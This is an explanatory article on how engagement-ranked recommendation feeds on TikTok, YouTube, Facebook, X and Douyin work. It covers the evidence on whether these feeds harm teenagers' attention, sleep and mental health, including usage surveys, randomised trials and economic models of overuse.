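# Recommendation feeds and harm to young people's attention and mental health

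## What are recommendation feeds, and how did they become central to young people's media?

A recommendation feed is the stream of posts or videos that a social media app shows in an order chosen by software for each user. The software, called a recommender system, predicts how the user will respond to each item it could show and puts the most promising items first. Netflix and Amazon use similar software to suggest films and products. On social media, the predicted response is mostly engagement, meaning any recorded action on an item, such as a like, a comment, a share or time spent watching. Since the mid-2010s, these feeds have supplied most of what young people see on social media. Over the same period, parents, doctors and governments have come to suspect that the feeds harm teenagers' attention and mental health, but researchers have not settled whether they do.

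Companies rank posts by engagement partly because they lack a better measure. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, explains in an essay that a company may care about advertising revenue or about users coming back next month, but a computer can't use either goal directly to choose which video to show one person at a given moment. It can use engagement to score every item immediately. Ranking by engagement also suits the business, since the platforms earn most of their money by selling their users' attention to advertisers. The older alternative is the chronological feed, which lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

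### From friends' posts to strangers' videos

Facebook stopped showing posts in strict date order in 2009, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Instagram wants to change your news feed*. YouTube made the next large change in March 2012. Until then, its search results and suggestions had favoured videos that people clicked on, which rewarded lurid thumbnails even if nobody stayed to watch. The company switched to favouring videos that would add most to a viewer's total watching time, including time spent on later videos in the same sitting. Daily views fell by about 20% in a day, VideoNuze recounts, and the engineer in charge remembered colleagues close to panic, but time spent watching rose at once. YouTube said that year that it took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they had found, and much of the later argument about feeds is over whether that is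 right.

Twitter and Instagram began moving away from chronological feeds in 2016. In February, Twitter started putting tweets it expected a user to want at the top of the feed, at first only for people who opted in, with plans to switch the feature on for everybody within weeks. Fortune (2016) reported that London's transport authority cut back its minor travel alerts because passengers could no longer count on seeing them in sequence. A month later, Instagram's *See Posts you Care About First in your Feed* (2016) announced that the order of posts would depend on the user's likely interest, the user's relationship with the poster and how recent the post was. The company said people missed 70% of their feeds on average, and it promised that all the posts would still be there. Owen (2016) noted for Nieman Lab that the change reached every user in June. Someone who saw only 30% of the feed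 would now see different posts, though still from accounts they had chosen to follow.

TikTok, which entered the US market in 2018, does not limit its main feed, For You, to accounts a user follows. Most users watch videos there from people they have never heard of. According to TikTok (2020), new users either pick a few categories, such as pets or travel, or get a general selection of popular videos. Their first likes, comments and replays then lead to more personal recommendations. Watching a longer video to the end strongly influences what the feed recommends. The maker's follower count is not a direct factor, so a stranger's first upload can in principle reach a large audience. The feed also never runs out, as posts from a few dozen friends would.

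TikTok's screen layout also helps it collect data. The app shows one video at a time and moves on only when the user swipes. Each swipe therefore records how long that person was willing to watch that video, according to a second paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Even a user who never likes or comments on anything supplies steady data.

Short-form video, meaning clips of seconds to a few minutes in an endless swipeable feed, soon spread to TikTok's rivals. Instagram launched Reels in 2020, and Facebook followed in 2021. YouTube began testing Shorts in India in September 2020, with videos limited to 15 seconds. When it brought Shorts to the United States in 2021, YouTube counted 6.5 billion daily views worldwide. That July, Google's *YouTube Shorts Goes Global* (2021) announced a test version for more than 100 countries.

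In November 2025, US federal judge James Boasberg found that Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends, as SpaceDaily reported. He ruled that Meta, which owns both apps, held no monopoly, largely because its apps had come to compete with TikTok and YouTube. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Key Excerpts*, quotes him as finding it "impossible to believe" that consumers would prefer the apps of a decade earlier. However, he was considering competition, and consumers of all ages, rather than young people's health.

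### How much teenagers use them

The newest US figures come from *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 conducted that autumn. About nine in ten use YouTube, at least six in ten use TikTok and Instagram, and 55% use Snapchat. Facebook use has fallen from 71% in 2014–15 to 31%. Most of these figures have barely changed since 2022, but the share who say they are on TikTok "almost constantly" has risen from 16% to 21%. Overall, 36% of teenagers say they use at least one of five platforms almost constantly.

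People recall their screen time poorly, so their hours of use are harder to establish than their habits. AllSides' *Teens Spend Average of 4.8 Hours on Social Media Per Day* (2023) reports a Gallup survey in which US teenagers estimated that they spent 4.8 hours a day across seven platforms. Tracking software gives more reliable numbers. *Children’s Passive Online Measurement* (2026), from the UK's online safety regulator Ofcom, tracked 701 children aged 8 to 14 for four weeks each and added separate tracking data on 15- to 17-year-olds from the research company Ipsos. The table compares the Ipsos times with the US survey answers.

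| Platform | US, 13–17: use it daily | US, 13–17: on it "almost constantly" | UK, 15–17: average time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 76% | 17% | 1 h 46 min |
| TikTok | 61% | 21% | 50 min |
| Instagram | 55% | 12% | 36 min |
| Snapchat | 46% | 12% | 35 min |

The four UK times total about 3 hours 47 minutes of the 6 hours 20 minutes spent online. These figures exclude television sets, on which many teenagers watch YouTube, so the true total is probably higher.

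Ofcom found that daily time on social media and video services varied widely among the 8- to 14-year-olds, from 15 minutes for the lightest quarter of users to 3 hours 57 minutes for the heaviest. Fewer than half of these children used Snapchat, but the 13- and 14-year-olds who did spent 1 hour 49 minutes a day on it. If feeds do harm through the number of hours spent on them, the harm will fall mostly on a minority of children.

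### Phones, apps, hours and ranking

Public debate tends to treat smartphones, social media, the time spent on them and the ranking of the feed as one issue. Any of these can change while the others stay much the same, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the rest.

Smartphones carry maps, music, games and messages from parents as well as feeds. A school phone ban takes the device away for some hours but doesn't change the feed students see in the evening. Much of what happens on social media doesn't involve a feed either. *Teens' Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat* (Faverio, Park and Gottfried, 2026) reports that 57% of Snapchat's teenage users send direct messages there every day, compared with 24% of TikTok's. An hour on Snapchat may be spent talking to friends and an hour on TikTok watching strangers, but surveys most often ask about time spent, which doesn't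 distinguish between the two.

Ranking is the narrowest of the four. In principle, a researcher can isolate its effect by giving some users a chronological feed without changing their phones, apps or friends, but in practice this also changes how much they use the app. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected the public results of such experiments in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months. Twitter users whom the company kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. So ranking does hold people's attention, as the companies designed it to. If users on a chronological feed turned out happier, the cause could therefore be the different posts or the smaller number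 of them.

### The alleged harms

Critics of the feeds allege that rapid, endless video weakens attention, that the apps reduce sleep, that seeing many idealised bodies makes teenagers dislike their own, that heavy use causes or worsens depression and anxiety, and that the systems direct vulnerable users towards material about self-harm. Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. Time spent on the apps could by itself reduce sleep, whatever is on the screen, whereas a worse body image depends on what the feed contains.

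Teenagers complain mostly about sleep and productivity. Faverio and colleagues found that 37% of teenage TikTok users say the app has hurt the amount of sleep they get, and 29% say it has hurt their productivity. Only 9% say it has hurt their mental health, while 19% say it has helped and 71% say it has done neither. On Instagram, the shares who say it has hurt or helped their mental health are about even, at 11% and 13%. Parents are more negative than teenagers. About a quarter think social media has hurt their own teenager's mental health, and 8% think it has helped.

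These answers deserve some weight, since teenagers know whether they were watching videos at one in the morning. The answers are a poorer guide to slow changes in mood, because teenagers can't know how they would have felt if they had never installed the app. 9% of TikTok's teenage users is a lot of people, even if more report a benefit.

### How researchers look for causes

Most of the early evidence consists of correlations. Two things correlate when they tend to rise and fall together across people, for example if teenagers who use social media more also report more symptoms of depression. The feed could be causing the symptoms, but unhappy teenagers may also scroll more, or something else, such as trouble at home, could cause both. Statistical adjustment can help rule out these other causes only if researchers measured them.

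A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to conditions by chance. In the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, a lottery decided who got the chronological feed, so the two groups were alike on average at the start. Any later gap between them must come from the feed or from luck, and statisticians can estimate how large a gap luck could produce. Trials are limited, though, because they usually last only weeks and change the app for scattered individuals while their friends carry on as before.

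A natural experiment uses an outside event in place of the lottery. For instance, when a US federal ban briefly took TikTok offline, its users lost the app regardless of their mood. But such events can mislead, because people may replace what they lost with something similar. According to the ruling that Lima-Strong excerpts, TikTok users switched to other apps, with the largest share of the freed time going to Facebook, followed by Instagram and then YouTube. Measuring teenagers' mood that week would therefore have shown what happens when one feed replaces another, but little about life without feeds.

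### What an effect size means

Studies of mood use questionnaires with different scales, so researchers convert their results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread in a population. The effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the SD. If a depression questionnaire has an SD of 10 points and the group with the feed scores an average of 2 points worse than the group without it, the effect is 0.2 SD. Correlations can be read in a similar way. If the correlation between use and distress is 0.1, teenagers one SD above average in use score, on average, 0.1 SD above average in distress.

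An effect of 0.2 SD counts as small by a convention that goes back to the psychologist Jacob Cohen. Its practical importance depends on how many more teenagers it puts at the far end of the scale. Suppose that scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and that 10% of teenagers are above the cut-off at which a clinician would start to worry. The cut-off is then 1.28 SD above the average. If every teenager's score gets worse by 0.2 SD, the cut-off is only 1.08 SD above the new average, and about 14% of teenagers are above it. In a school of 1,000 pupils, that raises the number above the cut-off from 100 to 140. A shift of 0.05 SD leaves the cut-off 1.23 SD above the average and puts about 11% above it, or nine more pupils than before in the same school. Few people would notice a change of 0.05 SD in a single child, but in a country with several million teenagers it would still put tens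 of thousands more above the cut-off.

This calculation assumes that everyone moves by the same amount, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that nine in ten teenagers are unaffected and the tenth gets worse by 0.5 SD. The average effect is again 0.05 SD, and the share of all teenagers above the cut-off is again about 11%. Among those affected, though, the share rises from 10% to about 22%. Readers can't distinguish these two situations from a study that reports only the average.

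## How does a feed choose the next video?

Averages across teenagers can hide large differences, partly because every teenager gets a different feed. When someone opens the app or keeps swiping, the recommender system gathers candidate videos and predicts how that user would respond to each one. It combines the predictions into a ranking score for each video, arranges the highest-scoring videos into a feed and records what the user does next. At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, this whole process must take less than half a second, according to the company's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). Companies have published a good deal about these steps, but they mostly don't disclose how much each predicted response counts towards the score.

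### Gathering candidates

YouTube holds billions of videos, and scoring all of them for every user would take far too long. A faster, rougher step first narrows them to a few hundred candidates, as the Knight First Amendment Institute explains. This step doesn't have to put the candidates in the right order, as long as it includes the good videos.

X, formerly Twitter, released the code for its main feed in January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). The updated description it published in May shows that the feed draws candidate posts from two sources (X, 2026). One part of the code collects recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another searches the whole platform for posts by strangers, which is the harder task and the more important one on TikTok.

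The feed uses embeddings to find posts from strangers. An embedding is a list of numbers that gives a user or a video a position on a kind of map with hundreds or thousands of dimensions instead of two. During training, the software adjusts the positions until users are close to the videos they have engaged with. Videos with the same audience therefore end up near each other, even if nobody has labelled them.

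Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions, the first for how funny a video is and the second for how informative it is. A user who mostly likes comedy has the embedding (0.9, 0.1), a comedy sketch has (0.8, 0.1), and a chemistry lecture has (0.1, 0.9). To compare the user with each video, the software multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. The sketch gets 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, while the lecture gets 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the sketch is the better candidate. In a real system, the software works out the dimensions from records of who watched what, and most of them have no obvious meaning.

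X uses a "two-tower" model to find posts that match a user, and so does Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, according to Pandaily's *Douyin's Algorithm Transparency Drive* (2025). One neural network turns the user's history into an embedding, and another does the same for each post. A post's embedding doesn't depend on the user, so the company can compute it in advance and only has to look for close matches when the user opens the feed.

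This method lets a feed suggest something a user has never looked for. YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan who gets jazz videos because other people who like the same tennis videos also enjoy jazz. The method can also pick up traits that users never disclosed. What people watch correlates with their age, gender and race, and the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that software looking for patterns in viewing can infer these traits even if no one intends it to.

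### Predicting each response

A larger and slower model then estimates how likely the user is to respond in each of several ways to each of the few hundred candidates. X's model gives 15 probabilities for every post, including the chances that the user will like it, reply, repost it, linger over it or follow its author, and that they will mark it "not interested", mute or block the author, or report it. Douyin also predicts whether someone will later return to a saved video or search for something related, according to Pandaily.

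The model bases these estimates mostly on past behaviour. The Knight First Amendment Institute calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching 20-second videos and skipping half of them, builds up a history of over half a million videos. Older ranking models could use only part of such a history. *SequenceO1* (2026) describes a Douyin model that reads up to 100,000 past items. In a month-long test, the Douyin model raised the measure of finished videos by 2.33% on Douyin and 3.49% on the app's lighter edition, compared with a version that combined a 10,000-item history with a separate module for older behaviour.

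*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) studies a TikTok-like app with over 400 million daily users, where a typical feed shows about 400 videos a day. At that rate, 100,000 items would cover about eight months of one person's feed.

### Combining the predictions into a score

A user may be likely to finish one video and likely to comment on another, so the system needs a way to compare them. In 2021, a TikTok employee gave The New York Times an internal document that explained the company's method to non-technical staff. Gizmodo reprinted the formula from the newspaper's report:

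P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(play time) × V(play time) + P(play) × V(play)

TikTok confirmed that the document was genuine. The document describes the equation as "highly simplified" but adds that the real one follows the same logic. The newspaper didn't define the terms, and Gizmodo took them for totals such as the number of likes a video already has. In *What Makes TikTok Tick*, an explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI, P is instead the predicted chance that this user will respond in a given way, E is an expected amount and V is the value the company puts on the response. The second reading is almost certainly right, because Douyin has since published the same rule in words. It multiplies the predicted probability of an action by the action's value weight to get the video's priority.

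The table scores two videos for one user. The weights are invented, as are the predictions, since the leaked formula came without numbers.

| Response | Weight | Video A: prediction | Video A: points | Video B: prediction | Video B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Comment | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Play time | 0.1 per second | 8 s | 0.80 | 20 s | 2.00 |
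| Play | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| **Ranking score** | | | **1.65** | | **2.88** |

Video B goes first, although the user is less than half as likely to like it as video A. Nearly all of B's lead comes from the user being expected to watch it for 12 seconds longer. For A to overtake B, a like would have to count for more than 22.5 points instead of 2. Even if the predictions are perfectly accurate, which video the user sees depends on what the company has decided to reward.

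The stated aim in TikTok's document is to add daily active users, and the two measures for this are whether people come back and how long they stay.

### What YouTube and Facebook chose to reward

In 2012, YouTube adopted a watch-time score that was roughly the chance that a user would click on a video multiplied by how long they would then watch. If a user has a 10% chance of clicking on a four-minute film and would watch all of it, its expected watch time is 24 seconds. A 15-minute compilation with a 4% chance of a click, also watched to the end, has an expected watch time of 36 seconds, so it ranks higher.

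YouTube later decided that some watch time was worth more than the rest. The engineer who wrote its public account admits to staying up late watching random videos when a language lesson would have been a better use of the time. According to Fortune (2019), the company changed the system in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time as "valued watch time" only if they give it four or five. Most people never see or answer such a survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict their ratings from the answers it does get. It checks the predictions against real answers that it kept out of the training.

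In the example, suppose the model predicts that 80% of the film's viewers would give it a high rating but only 40% of the compilation's would. The film now scores 24 × 0.8 = 19.2 seconds and the compilation 36 × 0.4 = 14.4 seconds, so the film ranks higher. This is only a rough picture, because YouTube says its system doesn't follow a set formula and weights signals differently for different people. For someone who shares every video, including bad ones, shares count for little.

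In 2010, Facebook's engineers still decided by hand how much more a photo should count than a piece of text, and how strongly to favour people the user had recently interacted with. By 2018, Facebook was using machine learning to predict how users would interact with a post, and it introduced a score for "meaningful social interactions". To calculate the score, Facebook multiplied the predicted chance of each interaction by a weight, added up the results and adjusted the total for how close the user was to the person posting. Engineers still set the weights. A reshare counted 30 times as much as a like, so a 1% chance of a reshare added as much to a post's score as a 30% chance of a like.

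The company said it wanted to show people more from friends and family and less from brands and the media. But in 2019 it found that posts which spread widely were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. In 2020 it cut the weight for reshares to 1.5 but left the weight for comments high. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay suggests that the 2020 change may also have backfired, because starting an argument is an easy way to get comments. This is a guess, since the leaked documents that revealed the weights mostly stop soon afterwards.

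The two companies therefore rewarded different people's behaviour. Someone who silently watches videos for an hour counts for a lot in a watch-time score but very little in Facebook's 2018 formula, which favours people who react publicly. YouTube's surveys come closer to measuring whether people are glad of what they saw, but they cover one video at a time rather than the whole evening.

When most videos on Douyin lasted 15 seconds, the company mainly ranked them by how often people watched to the end. That worked less well once people began posting longer videos, which are harder to finish, and the company moved to a score with many objectives.

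### Assembling the feed

A feed sorted only by score would soon become monotonous. If a user likes one comedian, every clip by that comedian will score well. X's ranking model can't correct for this because it scores each post independently of the others, so a later step lowers the scores of further posts by the same author. X also removes posts that the user has already seen or that contain words the user has muted, and finally checks for spam and gore. Separate code inserts the advertisements.

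TikTok's leaked document suggests penalties for videos that beg for likes and, to prevent boredom, for types of video the user has already watched that day. It also suggests a boost for creators the user has watched before, which would tend to make the feed more repetitive. Kuaishou goes further and compares whole sequences of videos. *DIRECTOR* (2026) describes a system in which several programs each generate an ordering and another program evaluates them. The system handles about 20,000 requests a second and answers 99% of them within 30 milliseconds.

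### Learning from the next swipe

A user's behavior in one feed becomes training data for the next. In a scrolling list, this data is hard to interpret. A user who responds to the first, third and sixth posts may have disliked the others or may never have looked at them. People also pay more attention to posts near the top, so engineers have to estimate how much a post's position affected the response. TikTok mostly avoids these problems by showing one video at a time, so each swipe is a response to a particular video.

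Short videos also produce more of these answers per hour. Users of the TikTok-like app spend about 1.8 hours a day on it and give about 400 answers. Someone who spent the same time on ten-minute videos would watch about 11. Douyin says its recommendations can adjust within minutes. *What Makes TikTok Tick* recounts that The Wall Street Journal set up more than 100 automated accounts on TikTok in 2021, each with assigned interests, and that the feed identified most of those interests in less than two hours. It did so mainly from how long the accounts watched, what they replayed and where they paused. TikTok offers keyword filters and a "not interested" button, but it recommends in its documentation, quoted in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), that people "simply use and enjoy the app".

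A system that learned only from past behaviour and always chose the video with the highest predicted score might never show a climbing video to a teenager who had never come across the sport, so it would have no data on whether she liked it. Engineers therefore set aside part of the feed for exploration, which means showing items whose appeal to the user is uncertain. The app loses a few seconds if she swipes the climbing video away, but if she watches it twice, her embedding moves towards climbing and more such videos follow. Exploration also gives new uploads a chance to find an audience before they have any viewing record.

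The Knight First Amendment Institute singles out TikTok for how much it explores. Douyin lets the public try exploration in an online demonstration (Huanqiu, 2026). Visitors drag a slider to add randomness to the ranking, and the list of videos becomes more varied. The company presents this as a cure for narrow feeds. Exploration does add variety, but it also tests for whatever holds a user's attention, which can include content the user would rather not have found.

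### How the newest systems work

Since 2025, several companies have rebuilt parts of the pipeline using the methods behind chatbots. *PLUM* (He, Heldt et al., 2025) describes a version of Google's Gemini language model that now gathers candidates for YouTube, including Shorts. The system first gives every video a short series of codes, running from broad to specific, so that similar videos share their opening codes. The model learns from viewing histories written in these codes, along with titles, captions and other text. It then continues a user's history as a chatbot continues a sentence, and the codes it produces identify the videos to consider. Fewer than 5% of these codes match no video.

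In a live test on Shorts, adding the model's suggestions raised the click rate by 4.96%, the number of engaged users by 0.28% and YouTube's satisfaction measure by 0.39%, compared with adding the same number of suggestions from the best older model. The new model also spread its recommendations more widely, with about 13 times as many different Shorts making up 95% of what it showed.

At YouTube, other models still rank the candidates. Kuaishou's OneRec replaces the separate gathering and ranking steps with a single model. By June 2025, it handled about a quarter of requests and had raised time spent by 0.54% on the main app and 1.24% on the lighter one. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) reports that one model replaced more than 15 candidate generators and the rankers behind them at the Russian streaming service Yandex Music, and that the number of active users rose by 1.41%.

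Such complete replacements are still the exception. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (November 2026) treats gathering candidates as the usual job for these models. The ranking model Tencent describes in *TGR* (2026) borrows the new design but still scores each item.

Feeds have changed their models more than the way they weight engagement. X says it has removed every hand-made rule about what makes a post relevant and leaves that to a model trained on engagement, but it still multiplies each predicted action by a weight and adds up the results. OneRec replaces the fixed sum with a learned score that can differ from user to user. But it learns that score from clicks, likes and long views, and engineers still adjust how much each counts in training.

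### Two common mistakes about feeds

Social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay argues that their expertise goes into the design of the apps and hardly at all into the ranking, which looks for patterns in behaviour. Douyin similarly says on its website that its algorithm finds correlations "rather than understanding the content itself" (quoted in Feng, *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure*).

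That description is becoming dated, since the newer models do process content. Kuaishou's model uses each video's caption, speech, on-screen text, cover and five still frames to predict behaviour, but it contains no theory of why people behave as they do. A feed can still be harmful without such a theory. If videos that make a 14-year-old worry about her skin also keep her watching, the software can find and use that pattern without any concept of worry.

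Feeds predict individual choices less accurately than people may assume. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok they engage with only a little over 5%. On the TikTok-like app, people watch about 120 of their 400 daily videos for five seconds or more and skip the other 280 sooner than that. Kuaishou's own models estimate the average chance of a like at only about 3% to 4%. That estimate can be accurate even though nearly every video goes unliked. Users tolerate this because swiping takes almost no effort and another video is already there.

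## Can a feed that maximises engagement leave its users worse off?

Because swiping takes so little effort, people can go on watching without much wanting to. Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, and stated preferences, which people report when asked. An engagement-based ranking score relies on revealed preferences. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that relying on them can hurt users even if the company's only aim is to make them happy. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, without knowing whether the guest loved the crisps or was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

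### Two selves on one phone

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the video in front of it. After each video, it automatically moves on to the next with probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness". Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing that the impulsive self may take over.

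Each video is worth v to the reflective self while that self is still interested, and after each video its interest continues with probability q. Watching a video also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the person could have been doing.

A session then has two parts. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1−q) videos on average and gains v−W from each. If q is 0.9, that makes 10 videos. After that it wants to leave, but it can't until the impulsive self lets go. If p is 0.8, there is an 80% chance of one unwanted video, a 64% chance of a second and so on, which adds up to an average of p/(1−p) = 4. Each of these costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the two parts gives:

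Expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

Expected benefit = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away and the session length is zero. The table sets W at 1.

| Feed | p | q | v | Session length (videos) | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Moreish | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 14 | 1 |
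| Barely worth opening | 5/6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 15 | 0 |
| Not worth opening | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Better videos | 0 | 0.929 | 1.529 | 14 | 7.4 |

The company sees only session lengths. If it gradually makes the feed more moreish, sessions grow from 10 videos to 15, which looks like success, and then the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users. They also prove that the pattern doesn't depend on these particular numbers. When only p can change, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user with a benefit of zero, because as long as any benefit remains, a slightly higher p would lengthen the session.

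The last row shows the opposite case, in which the company has found videos that are worth more and stay interesting for longer, but are not more moreish. Sessions again reach 14 videos, but the benefit rises to 7.4. The company can't distinguish this feed from the very moreish one, whose users get a benefit of 1, by session lengths alone.

Most real changes probably do some of each, since a funnier video is both more enjoyable and harder to stop watching. Suppose v rises by 0.04 whenever p rises by 0.1. From the same starting point, the benefit climbs from 5 to a peak of 6 when p reaches 0.5, and sessions lengthen to 11 videos. Up to that peak, engagement is a good guide to what users want. After it, sessions keep getting longer while the benefit falls, reaching zero at a p of about 0.9, when sessions last 18.6 videos.

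Engagement can also be a misleading measure of benefit when no video is moreish, if the feed takes longer to give people what they came for. Someone might watch a series of 20 repair videos at a v of 1.2, for a benefit of 4, when shorter instructions would have given them a benefit of 5 in 10 videos. In the model, these are the only two ways that increasing engagement can fail to increase the benefit. If no video is very moreish and all are worth about the same, maximising engagement comes close to maximising the benefit.

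### What the model leaves out

In this model, a feed that maximises engagement leaves users worse off than a better feed would, but on average no worse off than they would be without the app, because the reflective self would otherwise stay away. The comparison with no app holds only if the reflective self knows how moreish the feed is. If p is 0.9 but the user believes it is 0.8, they expect a benefit of 1, open the app and lose 4.

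The model is simpler than a real feed in other ways. Every video comes from the same random mix throughout the session, whereas a real feed adapts as the user swipes. Yesterday's session has no effect on today's, so the model leaves out habit. The company looks only at session length, although real companies record much more. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the reflective self's wishes are what the person really wants, but an evening of silly videos may be worth something even to a person who had planned to read.

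Users can also try to train the feed. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) extends the model to a user who knows that the algorithm learns from what they do. If one kind of content holds the impulsive self for longer, the algorithm will offer only that content unless the reflective self turns it down so often that showing it no longer maximises engagement. To change the feed, the user has to skip things they would otherwise have clicked on.

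### Do people use the apps more than they want to?

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this with a randomised trial in *Digital Addiction* (2021). In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, but not TikTok.

In one experiment, a randomly chosen group could set daily limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and most of the group couldn't immediately override them. People who always used their apps exactly as much as they wanted would not need such limits. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them through the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limits.

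Participants chosen by a separate lottery received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the next three weeks for 12 minutes a day less. So use is partly a habit, which Kleinberg's model doesn't include.

People also slightly underestimated their future use. The control group's predictions were too low by about six minutes a day, or 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded participants of their recent use.

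Allcott and colleagues used these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems account for 48 minutes, or 31%, of daily use. This is higher than the 22 minutes in the trial because extra use today also strengthens the habit. The 22-minute figure is more reliable, since the model's estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how quickly habits fade.

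Here too, people vary widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy paper on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. It puts the cost of this overuse at about $20 billion a year across American users, but also cites estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. On these figures, the typical user watches too much but would still rather have the app than not.

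The people paid to cut down scored 0.09 SD higher on a well-being index. The gain came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were too small to distinguish from chance.

This is good evidence that many adults want help to use these apps less. It is weaker evidence against engagement-based ranking, because the researchers never changed anyone's feed. Some of the overuse may come from notifications, friends' messages or the habit of picking up a phone. Participants also had guidance in the surveys on setting their limits, and Allcott and colleagues expect the tool alone would have had a smaller effect. On the other hand, the trial came before most of the growth in short-form video, which may be harder to stop watching.

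### Do people want what the ranking picks?

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied Twitter's ranking in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, they collected the top 10 tweets that the algorithm had chosen for each of 806 users, along with the 10 most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users about each tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

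Users rated the tweets the algorithm chose only 0.06 SD higher than the chronological ones, a tiny gain compared with the large increase in use that the ranking brings. They rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 SD lower. The algorithm's tweets expressed much more anger (0.47 SD), and users said they felt angrier, sadder and more anxious after reading them, but also slightly happier.

The result fits the idea that what users engage with can differ from what they say they want, but it doesn't show that the ranked feed was worse overall, since users slightly preferred it.

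Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each user's 20 or so tweets by the user's own survey answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, so giving people what they say they want isn't always better for everyone else. Survey answers are also an imperfect record of what people want, because some respondents may describe the person they would like to be.

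A newer study of the same platform, now called X, suggests one way the mismatch could arise. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to detect the same values in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own values. A repeat of the study again found a negative match for Democrats but a very slight positive one for Republicans.

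People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but their replies hardly followed this pattern, presumably because people often reply to argue. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which angry replies bring more posts to be angry about, though they haven't tested this with an experiment.

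In experiments with 141 and 250 people, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let users choose how much weight their feeds gave to each value. The resulting feeds were very different from the users' engagement-based feeds.

All of this work concerns adults, and the two audits covered a platform where text and politics matter much more than on TikTok.

### Are teenagers more exposed?

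Allcott and colleagues suggest that teenagers may form habits more easily than adults and be less aware of their own lapses in self-control. In the two-selves model, this would mean a higher p and a reflective self that underestimates it, a combination that can leave users worse off than having no app. But the data include nobody under 18. Participants were 34 on average, and the effects were similar among those under 30, whose average age was 24. Allcott and colleagues add that teenagers may also benefit more from social media and may not yet have settled views about how much of it is good for them, which would make it hard to define overuse at 14.

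The best direct evidence concerns sensitivity to reward. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* had modelled likes as rewards that lead people to post again sooner, but its data couldn't be separated by age. In *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*, da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) applied the same kind of model to the Instagram posts of 7,718 adolescents and 8,895 adults in their thirties. On average, adolescents adjusted their posting in response to likes 44% more strongly than the adults did. Sensitivity varies so much among people of every age that this gap is only 0.08 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen teenager would be more sensitive than a randomly chosen adult about 52% of the time.

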